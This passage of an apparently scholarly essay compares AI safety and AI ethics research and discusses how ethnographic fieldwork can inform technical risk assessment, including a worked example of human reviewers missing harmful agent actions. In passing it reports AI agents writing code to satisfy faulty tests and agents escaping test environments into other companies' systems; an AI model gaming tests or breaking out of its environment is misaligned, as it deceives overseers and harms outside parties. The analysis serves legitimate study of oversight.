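Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views. Some of their readers have gone further. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research.

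Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds the label useful up to a point. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both take voting for granted. Naming these shared assumptions can help outsiders notice them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs the label covers as though they held them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because anyone who believes AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it, whatever they think of people who will live a million years from now.

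Some effective altruists accept part of the history. *noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that some proposals for a safer future could worsen inequality, but calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics.

The history of eugenics is a good reason to check these organisations for eugenic attitudes today, for instance in whom they hire or whose complaints they ignore, but it can't show whether an AI could escape human control. Gebru and Torres were mainly trying to explain why people build AGI, and if AGI is dangerous, that gives Gebru and Torres another reason to object to building it. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky holds roughly the same position.

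Their paper also contains an argument that doesn't depend on history. According to its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can test a system built for a specific use but can't properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A safety researcher might answer that testers can still look for particular dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, but she would have to admit that no such list is ever complete. METR's reviewers said something similar when they found Anthropic's report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, so the two camps are closer on this point than their tone suggests.

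### What twenty forecasters are worth

The social origin of a belief matters when people treat agreement as evidence. Forecasters who influence one another may make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is weaker evidence.

Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose that *n* forecasters estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have the same variance, and that any two errors have the correlation *r*. If the errors are independent, *r* is 0, and if everyone makes the same error, it is 1. The variance of the average's error is then the variance of a single forecast, multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* and divided by *n*. With *m* independent forecasters, it would be the single variance divided by *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the average is worth:

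*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For twenty forecasters with *r* = 0.5, that is 20 divided by 10.5, or about 1.9. The table also includes two of the group sizes from the forecasts of human-level AI in *Big Picture AI Safety*. The values of *r* are only illustrative.

| Forecasters | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 154 | 154 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
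| 1,714 | 1,714 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

When forecasters' errors are correlated, adding more people to a survey eventually does little to improve the average forecast. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the survey average can never be more accurate than the average of 1/*r* independent forecasts. When *r* is 0.5, a survey of 1,714 people is about as accurate as the average of two people who have never met or read the same things.

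Fieldwork can show why forecasters might share errors. An ethnographer might learn that most people in an office took their date for human-level AI from one report, or that they compare numbers before filling in a survey. But this would only show that their forecasts agree. Forecasts can agree without sharing an error, as when two meteorologists both correctly predict rain.

She can't measure *r* either, because that requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Researchers could estimate *r* from settled questions, such as when a model would pass a certain test, but the errors people share on those questions may differ from the ones they share about extinction.

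An ethnographer may show that a group's estimates of AI risk have a common source, but this alone doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. If everyone in an office relied on a report that was wrong about the supply of computer chips, they may all be too worried or all too calm. A common source is therefore a reason to be less sure of the group's average, in both directions. It isn't enough to debunk the estimates, and the same reasoning applies to a department full of sceptics.

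### Living with the bomb

The second conflict is about method. Ethnographers study what exists, and AI has never caused a catastrophe. A safety researcher can argue that field notes are useless because a danger posed by a new kind of machine won't show up in the habits of people who work with existing ones. The ethnographer can answer that nobody has observed the catastrophe, so safety researchers also have only what people now say about it, and someone should examine how people come to say it.

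Andreessen's complaint that claims about AI risk are untestable is only partly right. One philosopher has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. That claim can be tested, but waiting until after 2100 doesn't help someone who has to decide now. A capable AI can also have the wrong aim, so it could be clever enough to destroy the world and still follow a faulty instruction blindly, which Andreessen considers a contradiction. The agents in Vaid's experiments were able programmers, and they used their ability to produce an answer they could identify as wrong.

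Two anthropological studies of nuclear weapons experts are a good test of what fieldwork can do when everyone is trying to prevent the same event. In 1984 Carol Cohn attended a two-week summer workshop run by American defence intellectuals, the civilians who work out nuclear strategy, and then spent a year at their university centre. Her article *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes how they talked. They called a bomb "clean" if it did more damage by blast than by radiation, and they called dead civilians "collateral damage". They treated Cohn as ignorant when she asked questions in ordinary English, and took her seriously once she learned the jargon. She enjoyed speaking it, but found that it left her no way to say what worried her. It had no word for peace, and the nearest term was "strategic stability".

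Hugh Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist before he studied the weapons designers at Livermore. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes the designers as mostly thoughtful, with more varied politics than he had expected. They shared a belief that they built the weapons so that nobody would ever use them. He argued that nuclear tests served partly as rituals that gave young scientists standing and made participants feel that people could control the bomb.

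Both studies describe a culture with its own jargon, ceremonies and comforting beliefs. The nuclear danger was not a product of that culture, since the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, and neither Cohn nor Gusterson concluded otherwise. Cohn was alarmed because the language made the danger easier to live with.

One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that Hiroshima had shown everyone what a single bomb could do. There has been no such demonstration for an AI that escapes human control, and Cohn's work can't provide one. The nuclear studies show only that a community can seem very odd to an anthropologist and still be right about the danger it works on.

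Fieldwork can study events that could lead to a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe itself has never happened. No two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out nuclear war, but there have been false alarms. In November 1979, for example, a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack, and officers had to work out that it was false. A researcher can study how people handle such alarms. With AI, she could study how long a company takes to notice that an AI agent has got into someone else's system.

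### Eighty-one papers on losing control

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what academic papers take for granted when they describe an AI beyond human control. They searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 items, which they narrowed to 81 by removing duplicates, reading abstracts, and then reading the remaining papers more closely. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper with a common list of questions.

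Many of the papers define AI by comparison with people and cite its victories in games as a measure of progress. A large share link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and present these as traits machines will acquire in time, without showing how. Bareis and colleagues found that the papers often switch from AI to AGI at this point and seldom define AGI well.

Bareis and colleagues also found many calculations in the papers they studied. One paper estimates that a certain kind of AI agent could reduce the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. They think that such figures make a guess look objective and its author look like an expert. Their third finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, politics or companies that any future AI would depend on. The exceptions include a paper by Singler and one by the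 philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity will slow AI down.

They use these results to derive questions for readers to ask about a paper. What counts in the paper as proof that people have lost control? Does it discuss who owns the infrastructure? Would its authors gain from drawing attention to the danger? These are good questions, provided readers also ask them about papers that play down the danger.

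Their conclusion goes further than the evidence. They call these futures speculative "wishful worries", a term for problems it would be nice to have, and say that policymakers shouldn't treat them as a priority. But they also hold that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved. Even if 81 papers argue badly for a claim, the claim may still be true. And an omission weakens an argument only if the argument depends on what was left out. A prediction that AGI will arrive by a certain date depends on an assumption about chips, while the claim that a very capable system might not obey its makers doesn't.

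The sample is also a poor guide to the best case for existential risk. Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journals because they expected careful argument there. They admit that such journals don't contain every view in the field; safety researchers often publish elsewhere. The search also came almost two years before agents got out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Autonomous AI agents were a more speculative idea in 2024 than they are now.

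The introduction names Andreessen among the longtermists who spread alarm about AI and says that his political connections helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but he has argued that the risk is unfounded. This error shows how easily a social account can go wrong. Brennan's objection to TESCREAL also applies here, because people who share premises and investors and go to the same dinner parties can still want opposite things.

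### Whose harms come first

AI ethics, in the narrow sense used in this dispute, is the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of data labellers. Its researchers can point to people whom AI has already hurt. When a hiring program rejects women, the victims and the cause can be identified, and a court can order a remedy. Money and attention devoted to a hypothetical superintelligence might have gone to these people instead. Some ethics researchers add that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would also affect them. Companies may also profit from the focus on superintelligence. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

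Safety researchers reply that extinction is the only harm after which nobody can sue, apologise or try again, and it would kill the people whom AI already mistreats along with everyone else. This view doesn't require caring about the far future. As Brennan notes, most people who fear advanced AI expect it soon, so its victims would be people alive today. If the chance of extinction is even a few per cent, it would be reckless to ignore it until there is a clear case to study.

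The two camps also use "safety" to mean different things. Wang compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats a system as safe if it doesn't cause unintended harm in ordinary use, including discrimination. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. At the 2023 AI summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" The woman's case doesn't fit the definition that existential-risk researchers use, but that definition doesn't answer Harris's question about whose safety the summit was for.

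In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI, whether the harm is a biased loan decision or a terrorist attack. Funders and officials would then judge each project on its merits. This would bring more people into the discussion and stop anyone from dismissing a project by defining it as outside AI safety. But a project's merits depend partly on how likely the harm is, which is what the camps disagree about most.

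Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the camps deal with each other:

| Mode | What people do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Newcomers and people with mixed views stay away |
| Disengagement | Refuse to discuss the disagreement | Caricatures survive, such as the idea that all safety researchers are longtermists |
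| Compartmentalised coexistence | Attend the same conferences but keep to separate panels | Nobody works on problems that fall between the fields |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements and work together where they can | A compromise may water down what either side wanted |

They see some value in confrontation, which can expose assumptions that people would otherwise be too polite to challenge, but they prefer bridging. Bridging could connect the communities, their worldviews, or the problems they work on, and they argue for starting with the problems. Two researchers who will never agree about the moral importance of future generations may still need the same test to work, and collaboration might later bring the communities together.

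Researchers compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers to find out whether the two fields share problems. As expected, injustice and facial recognition come up almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoors" in models almost only in the safety papers. But both groups worry about models that nobody can interpret, weak governance and unreliable benchmarks. For example, if a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model's score will be equally misleading whether a researcher is measuring bias or skill at cyberattacks.

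Ethics and safety researchers can work on the same problem with different aims. Both want explanations of a model's decisions, but ethics researchers want them so that people can hold someone responsible when the model fails, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. Many of their methods overlap, so cooperation makes sense. But a company with one team for this work must still decide whether the team spends its time on refused loans or on signs of deception.

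The overlap may also be shallower than it looks, since one of the two researchers classified all 3,550 papers using only their titles and abstracts. The researchers found that safety papers have become more like ethics papers, but they suspect that some of the recent convergence comes from people using AI to write. They also left out blog posts, which make up much of what the safety community reads.

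Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they didn't try to bridge the AI safety and AI ethics communities or their worldviews because that would take extensive sociological and anthropological research. They add that scholars have partly mapped the AI safety community, but that no equivalent study of AI ethics exists. Bloor's principle of symmetry would require one. An ethnographer could spend a year among the critics of AI safety and ask them the same questions she would ask its members: who pays for the work, which doubts people keep to themselves, and what happens to those who change their minds.

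## Checking whether an ethnographic study holds up

Someone who tests AI models for a living might have to decide how far to believe an ethnographer's book or article about a year spent among members of the AI safety community or its critics. The tester can't rerun the fieldwork the way Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 attack, but she can examine how the ethnographer worked. If the study doesn't give enough detail for that, she has some reason to doubt it.

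In the commentary *Key points for an ethnography of AI* (2024), anthropologists welcome the fact that scholars in other fields have begun calling for ethnographies of AI. They warn that the results may be distorted unless researchers do committed fieldwork (even if it is short), build trust with participants, and pay attention to data that are subtle, ambiguous or "absent-present". They think researchers often overlook such data.

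A study of an AI company could go wrong without them. A visitor who comes only for demonstrations will describe the company on its best days. If the staff don't trust her, they will recite the official procedure. If she writes down only what people say, she will miss moments like the five-second silence after R.'s question in the invented field note, which may be the most informative part of the meeting.

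### What to look for

The first things to check are how long the researcher observed and what they observed. In the chatbot-team study, the researcher spent most of her 70.8 hours observing how the team designed and tested the chatbot, and Szymanski and colleagues say they stopped before the chatbot went into long-term use. The study can therefore support claims about how the team chose its tests, but not about whether those tests predicted how the chatbot would perform with real lecturers.

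For each important claim, it helps to know whether the researcher saw it happen or heard about it from somebody. The chatbot team's project manager said that the criteria the developers had written alone would score about six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to "probably nine". This was a guess, and the study gives no scores from before and after the experts' workshops. Counts of what people said also need care. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviewer gradually changed the questions as participants gave feedback and didn't always word them the same way, so the number of experts who accepted the standard story of an AI takeover is not quite a count of answers to one question.

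A good study also describes cases that didn't fit, like the three at NASA that made Vaughan abandon her first hypothesis. Szymanski and colleagues deliberately interviewed experts with different specialisms and degrees of involvement, including one who was often "the most skeptical person in the room". But they don't report looking for episodes that contradicted their account, such as a criterion that the experts did rewrite.

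Technical readers sometimes look instead for a measure of agreement between coders. The usual one is kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, *p*, with the rate expected by chance, *c*:

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose two coders agree on 90 per cent of passages, but each labels 90 per cent of them "routine". They would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. Navaie reports a much higher kappa of 0.79 for a trial of a scoring scheme on eight alignment papers. A high kappa shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but two engineers could both label T.'s opinion "grader error" and be wrong.

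Several kinds of source are better than one if they are likely to be wrong for different reasons. In their drift paper, Barkett and colleagues suggest collecting the accounts of safety researchers who left AI companies and treating agreement among them as support. The three they name, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all left OpenAI, so any agreement among them is better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry. They may also have discussed their accounts with each other. Minutes of the meetings they describe would be a better check than another resignation letter.

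The researcher should describe her background and views and how they affected her choices. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which used surveys and interviews to ask experts about the place of research on people in AI safety and ethics, does this fairly well. Its authors explain that some of them prefer quantitative methods and others qualitative ones, so they combined both. Three of them also engage with technical AI safety, but all of them do research on people, so they have a professional interest in hearing that AI safety needs more of it. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how they treated experts who disagreed.

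Readers can check a study's technical understanding by picking a passage about something they know well. For example, the chatbot team's technical lead complained that the AI judge's scores were inconsistent. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero might steady them, but adding something to the prompt could change them again. Szymanski and colleagues present two problems as one. Repeating the same prompt would measure the randomness, while rewording it would measure how sensitive the judge is to phrasing. The distinction hardly affects their account of how the team worked, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to use the judge.

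Participants should have had a chance to respond to the findings, though not to veto them. Boisjoly's complaint about "puppets" exposed a weakness in Vaughan's explanation that she couldn't have found in the documents. The absence of complaints is harder to interpret. Someone posted the abstract and introduction of *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* on LessWrong, where many of the people it describes could see it. The post drew three comments, about who had written the text and how hard it was to read. Readers may have agreed with the findings, or they may have stopped reading before they got to them.

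The last thing to check is when the fieldwork took place, which can be years before publication. The gap matters if the claim depends on a particular model or tool. The chatbot team's use of synthetic conversations may date quickly, since a team with a newer model might not need to train one at all. But in ten years, people will probably still be skipping checks because they lack time.

### What one case can support

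Studying one organisation thoroughly, as Vaughan did with NASA, can show that a mechanism exists and how it works. One case is enough to refute the idea that disasters happen only when somebody breaks the rules, but it doesn't show how many organisations are drifting in the same way.

That is a question for statistics, which needs a sample from a defined population. In Navaie's pilot, none of ten alignment papers cited independent verification, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that do ran from 0 to 27.8 per cent. The same method gives an interval for companies. If a researcher studies *n* companies and finds the mechanism in all of them, the lower limit for the share of companies that have it is

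*n* / (*n* + 3.84)

For one company, the lower limit is 21 per cent and the upper limit is 100. A second company with the same result raises the lower limit to 34 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take 35 companies, far more than there are frontier labs. Even these figures assume that the researcher picked companies at random from a large population, but in practice she studies whichever ones let her in.

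A second site is much more useful if it differs in whatever the researcher thinks is the cause. Suppose she has watched testers at a lab dismiss failures in the week before a launch, and suspects that the launch date is the cause. She could then go to a government institute that tests similar models but has nothing to launch. If the testers there dismiss failures just as readily, the launch date can't be the whole explanation. Another cause might be grading software that raises so many false alarms that testers stop reading them. If the institute's testers investigate every failure, her suspicion gains support, though the institute's different pay, staff and legal duties could also explain the contrast.

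A study of several sites doesn't always support a comparison between them. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl studied computer-vision research across several labs, from building benchmark datasets to developing and using models. Such research can show how a decision in one place affects work in another. But if each site does a different job, a difference between them may come from the job rather than the suspected cause.

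Researchers can also use close reading to decide what to count. *From Paperclips to Bombs* begins with a qualitative study of how people on LessWrong describe AI risk. It then uses computer-assisted classification to measure whether the balance between tangible and abstract risks changed after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This second step provides frequencies, though only for posts on one forum.

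Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. This is good evidence that the mechanism isn't peculiar to NASA. But the review can't show what share of hospitals or oil companies have it, because it covered applications of the concept of normalization of deviance and so drew on researchers who were already looking for it.

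### Common failures and their signs

The trust that makes fieldwork possible can also lead a researcher to adopt her hosts' view. One sign is that she uses their terms as her own, writing "grader noise" without quotation marks. Another is that she describes their critics only as they do. Szymanski and colleagues write that the chatbot team "balanced rigor with time and resource constraints", which is probably how the developers would put it. A less friendly observer might say that the team trained a model on data nobody had checked. Both descriptions fit the facts, which the study reports.

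Other researchers write to expose the people they study. They attribute a discreditable motive to every action, and they either leave out their hosts' best argument or take it from the weakest spokesman. *Field-building* appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), whose title makes the editors' sympathies fairly clear. Ahmed spoke to Hendrix of the "manufactured urgency of AI safety". In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she calls Lucy Suchman's work a "mind cleanser" after too much time around people who don't question what "AI" means.

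Ahmed is at least unlikely to adopt her hosts' view. Her opinions don't discredit the article, but a reader who knows them will want to check whether it considers ordinary explanations for what the community does. Most academic fields also have prizes, grants and careers advice. Metcalf, one of the editors, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the issue's papers too negative or too quick to generalise about people. He attributed this to pressure not to criticise the computing community. He may be right, but reviewers also make such comments when a paper does generalise too quickly.

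A vivid anecdote can persuade readers more than it should. *Field-building* opens with a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins a forum and ends up building language models at a tech company. The article says that this scenario is hypothetical but approximates a real path. Many readers will remember the student better than the prize competitions, but she isn't evidence of how many people have taken that path. A simple test is to ignore the anecdote and see what evidence is left for the claim.

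Misunderstood technical terms are harder for an outsider to spot. The usual sign is a serious accusation that depends on the everyday meaning of one word, as the presidential commission's did when it read "waive" as "ignore". The researcher should be able to support their reading of a term by pointing to a manual, or to several people who use the word the same way.

"Ethnography" is a technical term that people misuse. *Ethnography and the fragility of presence* (2026) treats the researcher's presence as what distinguishes the method from others in the social sciences. If a methods section gives the number of interviews but doesn't mention any place where the researcher spent time, the work is an interview study, though it may be an excellent one. People may also call a publication ethnography because its author is known as an ethnographer. UCLA DataX calls Ahmed "a careful ethnographer",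 which may be fair, but *Field-building* relies mainly on documents.

### Three works compared

| Check | Szymanski and colleagues | *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* | Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and activities | 70.8 hours, mostly meetings and workshops | No long fieldwork | No fieldwork |
| Seen or said | Both | Mainly what the community published | What others published |
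| Contrary cases | Varied experts, but no reported search | Some grant-holders had little tie to the community | Name a rival explanation but don't test it |
| Kinds of source | Notes, interviews, messages, drafts | Forum posts, forecasts, papers, prizes | Accident inquiries, policies, research, press |
| Stated position | Computer scientists who study expert involvement | Critical, as Ahmed's interviews show | Affiliations only |
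| Technical understanding | Strong | Matters most where it judges safety research | Admit that AI failures are harder to inspect than O-rings |
| Participants' response | Follow-up questions, but no reported review of the draft | Public comments on an extract | None reported |
| Date | Summer 2025 | Begun in 2022, published in April 2024 | 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Weight | Heavy for this team, light for the industry | Fairly heavy for how the field grew, light for members' private views | Useful as hypotheses, light as evidence of drift |

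Adding up the rows into a score would be a mistake, because how far a study can be relied on depends on what it claims. Comparing the abstract with the limitations section is a quick way to find overreach. Barkett and colleagues say in their abstract that AI companies are predisposed to drift towards failure. The more reliable version is in their limitations section, where they write that "consistency is not proof" and acknowledge that AI developers are much more aware of such dangers than NASA was.

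Szymanski and colleagues say their findings demonstrate the central role of expertise in shaping the chatbot, but their account of the workshops suggests that its role was smaller. Likewise, the documents behind *Field-building* are stronger evidence for its account of how the field grew than for its claim that the people in the field form a single community.

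## Using fieldwork in a technical risk assessment

A model tester who has decided that an ethnographic study is sound still has to do something with it, and few safety researchers have tried. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,182 of them as AI safety. They wanted to know whether the field deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the safety papers named a Black community in its abstract. Their figures also show what kinds of evidence safety researchers use, compared with researchers in AI ethics:

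| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

One paper can count in several rows. The 1.1 per cent comes to about 24 safety papers in six years.

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Silva and Oduro had a language model classify the papers from titles and abstracts, so it would have missed small user studies reported only in the body of a paper. They defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe in very capable systems, and put most research on social bias under ethics, so some of the contrast comes from the definition. When a second model judged whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count, the two models agreed on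 85 per cent of papers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Conferences also cover only part of the field. Just 11 of the safety papers were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities, which labs and government institutes do regularly and publish elsewhere. Even if the classifier missed four out of every five studies of people, though, their true share would be only 5.5 per cent.

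Most researchers seem to think that studying people is useful. For *Studying People to Study AI*, 93 experts on AI safety and ethics answered a survey and 17 gave interviews. In every discipline with enough answers to compare, they valued such research more than they practised it, and they were keener on studying people in the field than in a laboratory. Interviewees wanted evidence of what harm means to the people who suffer it, because without it, benchmark designers have to guess. One technical researcher complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and declare it "the metric for goodness".

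Technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. Some doubts are reasonable. An expert on governance, for example, called existing trials of how people work with AI badly designed. Other doubts had more to do with status. One student in a theoretical group feared that if she studied people, colleagues would think she was there only because she was a woman. But respondents rated time, money and access to participants as the biggest barriers. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost about $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. The researchers recruited respondents mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together, so the survey probably overstates the field's enthusiasm for studying people.

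### Where it fits

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies other industries' standard risk assessment procedures to frontier AI and lists the unsolved problems at each stage. In simplified form, an assessor identifies the hazards, analyses how likely and how serious they are, tests the system, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and monitors what happens after release.

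Assessors often identify hazards through structured brainstorming. In one technique, they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system and ask what would follow. Brainstorming finds a hazard only if someone in the room can imagine it. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies concentrate on what a model can do or tends to do, and are less systematic about how people will deploy it.

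Research on users can add hazards to the list. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That shortcut is tolerable with an agent that doesn't game the tests, but Vaid's agents often wrote code to satisfy a faulty test. An assessor who had read only one of these studies could easily miss the danger of pairing such an agent with such a developer. Safeguards can also be hazards. Silva and Oduro mention papers which found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, and the people who install a filter may not think to list it as a hazard.

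The next step is to estimate how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats benchmarks mainly as evidence that a capability exists. They are a poor guide to how often people would use that capability or with what consequences. To estimate those, the assessor needs to know how people use and supervise the model. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed oversaw their agents at four points: they set limits before giving a task, planned it with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. An assessor who considered only the final review would overlook mistakes that developers catch earlier, and wouldn't ask what happens when developers are too busy to plan.

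Those interviews are better for identifying what to investigate than for estimating how often it happens. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, partly because people elsewhere worried about confidentiality agreements. The findings also rest on the developers' descriptions of their own work.

Fieldwork can improve a test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what it is said to measure. A company might measure human oversight by counting approvals or by asking reviewers how confident they are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to distrust both measures in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they checked less when rushed or when the AI had been right for a while. Several had noticed their own carelessness only after something visibly went wrong.

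The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code that passed the automatic checks despite a defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, and some ran checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers needed the planted defects to measure what people could catch, because neither the number of checks participants ran nor their confidence would have shown this.

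A decision about whether a risk is acceptable can depend on which test results the team checks. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards if a model solves at least 20 per cent of 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 21. The day before the release, a tester notices that three of the solved tasks were badly built and drops them. The score falls to 18 out of 97, or 18.6 per cent, and the release goes ahead. She may be right about all three, but if nobody looks for bad tasks when the score is 15, the corrections will usually favour release. A fieldworker who watched several rounds of testing could report whether the team examines convenient and inconvenient results with equal care.

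She could also find out who chose the standard of comparison. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's. Each addition can be small while the total keeps growing, so this practice can easily lead to normalization of deviance.

After an AI system is released, assessors rely partly on incident databases. Many depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may reflect what gets public attention rather than what is most likely or most severe. Near misses are even harder to find. A developer who stops an agent just before it deletes a folder has no damage to report, and she may not want to explain why it had access. A fieldworker who shares her office will probably hear about it.

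Suppose a fieldworker records 12 near misses in a month and finds only three of them in the company's log. The assessor can't assume that every office logs only a quarter of its near misses, but he now has a reason to ask why people didn't report the rest. The fieldworker has to agree beforehand on what she will pass on, perhaps the circumstances but no names. If her notes get someone into trouble, people will stop telling her about near misses too.

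### Ten thousand actions a month

An invented example shows how the methods can work together. An AI agent at a company proposes 10,000 actions a month, such as changing a customer's account or deleting old files, and people approve or reject each one. Past audits suggest that 50 of these actions are harmful. In its risk assessment, the company assumes that reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, so it expects 50 × 0.1 = 5 harmful actions to get through each month.

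A fieldworker sits with the reviewers for two months. On most days, the reviewers open the customer's file before they approve anything. In weeks when the company releases a new product, managers borrow half the reviewers to answer customers' questions, and the rest approve actions after reading only a one-line summary. According to the log, a quarter of the month's actions fall in release weeks. The fieldworker knows the reviewers are hurrying, but she can't count the harmful actions they miss, because she wouldn't recognise most of them either.

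The company's testers therefore plant disabled copies of harmful actions in the queue, having told the reviewers that they would do so at some point. In release weeks the reviewers catch 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. If harmful actions are spread evenly over the month, the new estimate is:

| | Harmful actions | Share missed | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 37.5 | 10% (still assumed) | 3.75 |
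| Release weeks | 12.5 | 60% (measured) | 7.5 |
| Whole month | 50 | 22.5% | 11.25 |

The expected number of misses has more than doubled, although the agent is the same. Release weeks account for a quarter of the actions but two-thirds of the misses.

The fieldworker gave the reason to treat release weeks separately, the log showed how much of the work fell in those weeks, and the testers measured the catch rate. Without her, the testers might have planted their actions in a quiet week and confirmed the 90 per cent figure. A manager could have dismissed her worrying account if the testers had not measured the catch rate.

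The testers could have found, more cheaply and without the fieldworker, that reviewers caught about 77.5 per cent of harmful actions, by planting such actions at random throughout the month. But the company might then have sent its reviewers on a training course, when they already knew how to check an action and did so whenever they had time. The fieldworker had seen managers take their colleagues away, which left them less time to check.

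The new figure also has weaknesses. With only 50 planted actions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate in release weeks runs from about 28 to 54 per cent, which puts the expected misses between 9.5 and 12.8. The assumption that harmful actions are spread evenly across weeks matters more. If half of them fall in release weeks, the expected misses are 25 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.6 = 17.5. Nobody has yet tested the 90 per cent catch rate for ordinary weeks.

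The fieldworker's explanation could also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. If that is the main cause, reviewers should do worse towards the end of any long day, with or without a release. The testers could check this by comparing how often reviewers caught the actions planted in the morning and in the afternoon.

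Meanwhile, the company could try delaying some release-week actions until an ordinary week. If half of them can wait, the expected misses fall to 43.75 × 0.1 + 6.25 × 0.6 = 8.125, provided the extra work doesn't make people hurry then as well.

### What a developer would do under thick alignment

Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wants developers to think about context much earlier. She calls her approach "thick alignment", after Geertz's thick description. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, this means analysing AI systems in context, including what people use them for, who has power, what incentives people have and what the systems mean to them. She thinks this analysis helps form human values as well as reflect them. "Thin alignment", by contrast, is the technical work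 of encoding values in a model.

Her best example is people's use of chatbots as therapists or companions. In the podcast *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she says that companies had aligned, to some degree, the chatbots that young people became attached to, in some cases with fatal results. She thinks this use is natural and that developers should have anticipated it.

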